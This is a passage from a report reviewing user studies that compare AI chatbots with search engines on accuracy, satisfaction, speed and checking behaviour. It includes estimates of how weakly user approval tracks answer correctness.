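Overall scores were almost equal, at 8.55 for the chatbot and 8.77 for Google. The chatbot group still rated its information higher in quality (5.90 against 4.62), was more satisfied, and finished in about 11 minutes, compared with 19 for the Google group. Participants answered the questionnaire after all three tasks, so the ratings can't show whether they were less satisfied with the answers that misled them.

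*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment by Liang and colleagues with Microsoft's Bing Chat and Bing Search. Across 24 tasks, people performed equally well with both tools but were more satisfied and felt more successful with the chatbot. Earlier studies of searchers found a similar gap between how successful people felt and how well they did.

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with the opposite mismatch between accuracy and preference. According to *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, a summary by the researchers' institute, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria. For theme parks, 59% of the ChatGPT group chose correctly, compared with 39% of the Google group. ChatGPT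 was also faster. Participants still preferred Google for future searches, which the institute attributes partly to habit and to trust in search engines.

Factors other than accuracy can therefore favour either tool. In this case, a company that judged the tools by whether people intended to use them again would have undervalued the more accurate one.

Medical decisions are harder, because the user has to know what to tell the assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults doctor-written descriptions of symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

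Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. All groups were about equally bad at choosing the right level of care, with 43% correct overall.

Part of the problem was that people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People also struggled to choose among the model's suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. If every condition on those lists came from the model, people kept about 69% of its right suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones. That gives acceptance a correctness-sensitivity of about 0.13, close to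 that of the weak thumbs-up. This estimate is rough because some people must have added ideas of their own.

After the tasks, Bean and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted language models and whether they would recommend them to family and friends. These are opinions about the technology as a whole, so they can't replace ratings of each piece of advice.

In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a trial with a newer model, 261 people each answered one of three health questions, such as whether traction helps with lower back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. Another also saw a summary by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer incorrectly. The false summary cut correct answers from 65.9% to 43.2%, but people's confidence in their answers barely changed (5.33 and 5.27 out of 7).

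A third group had the false summary plus a chatbot that coached them to check sources but wouldn't give the answer. They were right 52.2% of the time, not significantly different from the rate for the group with search results alone. Some found the coaching useful, but others resented it, and one complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". A provider that learned from such complaints might well remove the coaching, whether or not it helped.

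People can also become more confident without being shown a false summary. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) let participants choose whether to use search, chat or both. On one task, the share with the right answer fell from 64% before they looked it up to 36% afterwards, while their confidence rose.

### Satisfaction beside accuracy

The table gives the result for search first and the result for the assistant second. The last column shows whether a trial reported satisfaction separately for right and wrong answers, which is necessary to measure directly how much satisfaction depends on correctness.

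| Trial | People | Assistant | Accuracy | Satisfaction or nearest measure | Separate ratings for right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, cars | 90 | GPT-3.5 | 92% and 95% when the model was usually right, 93% and 47% when it tended to err | 3.10 and 4.41 out of 5 | No |
| Xu and colleagues, three lookup tasks | 95 | GPT-3.5 | 8.77 and 8.55 out of 10 | Higher with the assistant | No |
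| Liang and colleagues, 24 tasks (from *The Decision to Verify*) | – | Bing Chat | No difference | Higher with the assistant | None reported |
| Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, theme parks | 1,503, including the smartphone task | ChatGPT | 39% and 59% | Preferred Google for future searches | None reported |
| Bean and colleagues, medical decisions | 1,298 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Search better at naming conditions, no clear difference in choice of care | Trust and willingness to recommend | No |
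| *Can You Tell Me?*, health questions | 261, including the coached group | Gemini 2.5 Flash, made to err | 65.9% and 43.2% | Confidence, 5.33 and 5.27 out of 7 | No, since the summaries were meant to be wrong |

None of the rows has a "yes". Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment on sources did separate the two, but it had no search group.

In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants judged the accuracy of genuine answers and of answers with minor or major fabrications, then said how confident they were in each judgment. They were most confident about genuine answers and least confident about answers with minor fabrications. They evidently sensed some difference, but someone can also be confident that an answer is false, so their confidence doesn't measure approval of the answers.

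The other trials can't fill the gap, because a comparison between tools gives one equation with two unknowns:

difference in satisfaction = advantage from everything else + correctness-sensitivity × difference in accuracy

When two tools are equally accurate, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, the last term is zero regardless of correctness-sensitivity. Such a result shows that people can be more satisfied with one tool even when it is no more accurate, but it can't show how they would have reacted to a more accurate one.

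### Speed and ease

Much of the assistant's remaining advantage is probably speed. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the full publication of the car experiments, added written comments in which participants praised the assistant for quick replies and ease of use. The chatbot also saved time in the trials by Xu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues.

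This preference is reasonable, since the faster of two equally accurate tools is better. But satisfaction is not reliable evidence of accuracy, because people may rate a fast wrong answer higher than a slow right one.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) examines a case where chat was slower than search. In the experiment, 362 people from New York and New Jersey chose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some used menus and a simple search box, some used a chat assistant, and some used both. Everyone had a chance to win a ticket to the event they picked.

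| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the chosen event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Average value of the ticket to them | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

Chat was the slowest and the least satisfying. The result was the same with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though all three worked from the same list of events and only worded the replies. Slowness may not fully explain the lower satisfaction, because chat users couldn't see which kinds of event were available and often asked for ones that weren't.

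This trial can't measure accuracy, because no choice of concert is incorrect. It does show that satisfaction was a good measure on a matter of taste, where the user is the authority. The researchers inferred how much people valued each ticket from their choices between the ticket and various sums of cash. The group that was least satisfied with its events also valued its tickets the least.

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) compared Google with AI agents for people who search in groups. The agents made the work feel less demanding, but participants gave lower ratings for completeness and reliability to the agent that didn't search the web. So people don't judge these tools only by how little effort they take, although the lower ratings may reflect missing sources rather than mistakes.

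In two studies, students who used a language model scored higher than students who used search, with 83% against 78% in *Rethinking Search* (2025) and 88% against 80% in *Search in Transition* (2026). Some of the marks were for qualities such as coherence and conciseness, which language models are good at, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the students' work was more correct. In both studies, students who used both tools scored highest, at 90%.

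To separate the effect of accuracy on satisfaction from the effect of speed, a trial would have to compare right and wrong answers that the same assistant gives equally quickly.

### Fewer errors and less checking

The other difficulty grows as assistants improve. To measure how people react to wrong answers, researchers need wrong answers. The standard error of a correctness-sensitivity estimate is

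√(p_c(1 − p_c) ÷ n_c + p_w(1 − p_w) ÷ n_w)

where p_c and p_w are the approval rates for correct and wrong answers, and n_c and n_w are how many of each people rated. Suppose the true rates are those of the weak thumbs-up, 80% and 70%, and a trial collects 1,000 ratings.

| Accuracy of the assistant | Wrong answers rated | Estimated correctness-sensitivity, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 0.10 ± 0.07 |
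| 95% | 50 | 0.10 ± 0.13 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.10 ± 0.29 |

At 95% accuracy, the trial can no longer distinguish the weak thumbs-up from a signal that carries no information.

Higher accuracy also gives people less reason to check. Suppose checking a boiling point takes the cook two minutes, and acting on a wrong one wastes 20 minutes. Checking is worth the time only if more than one answer in ten is wrong. So the cook should check every answer from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and none from one that is right 95% of the time.

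In the section on checkable requests, people who check approve 10% of wrong answers and people who don't check approve 80%. The first assistant is wrong 20% of the time and the cook checks its answers, so the cook approves a wrong answer in 20% × 10% = 2% of all cases. The second is wrong only 5% of the time and the cook doesn't check, so the cook approves a wrong answer in 5% × 80% = 4% of cases. The second assistant makes three quarters fewer errors, but the cook approves twice as many wrong answers, even though nobody has behaved foolishly. The correctness-sensitivity of the cook's approval also drops from 0.80 to 0. Real users have different thresholds for checking, so the decline across a whole population would be more gradual.

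If the signal weakens this way, a provider that trained on approval would learn less about correctness from each rating as its assistant improved. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because obvious ones are easier to find and fix.

There is some evidence that people check assistants less than search engines. In the Nuremberg trial, 12% of the ChatGPT group visited another website, compared with 73% of the Google group. This doesn't prove that accuracy caused the difference, since people with a list of links usually have to open one to learn anything.

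People who rely on an assistant may also get less practice at checking claims. In *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), 961 people judged whether claims were true. Those who used an AI fact-checking system made the largest immediate gains in accuracy and confidence. Ten days later, without the system, they judged new claims no better than people who had only read unrelated news, while people who had done their own searching kept a large advantage. If this happens outside experiments, users who depend on an assistant could become worse at noticing its mistakes, even if it makes them more accurate in the short run.

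Researchers can get enough errors to study by planting them, as in *Can You Tell Me?*, or by choosing questions that a model tends to get wrong, as Spatharioti and colleagues did. If half of the answers were wrong, researchers would need about 1,200 ratings to measure a signal like the weak thumbs-up to within five percentage points. The Nuremberg trial had more participants than that. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and people who see many errors will start to look for them. A provider could instead study natural errors in its own logs, but if its assistant were right 99% of the time, the provider would have to check about 60,000 answers to find 600 wrong ones.
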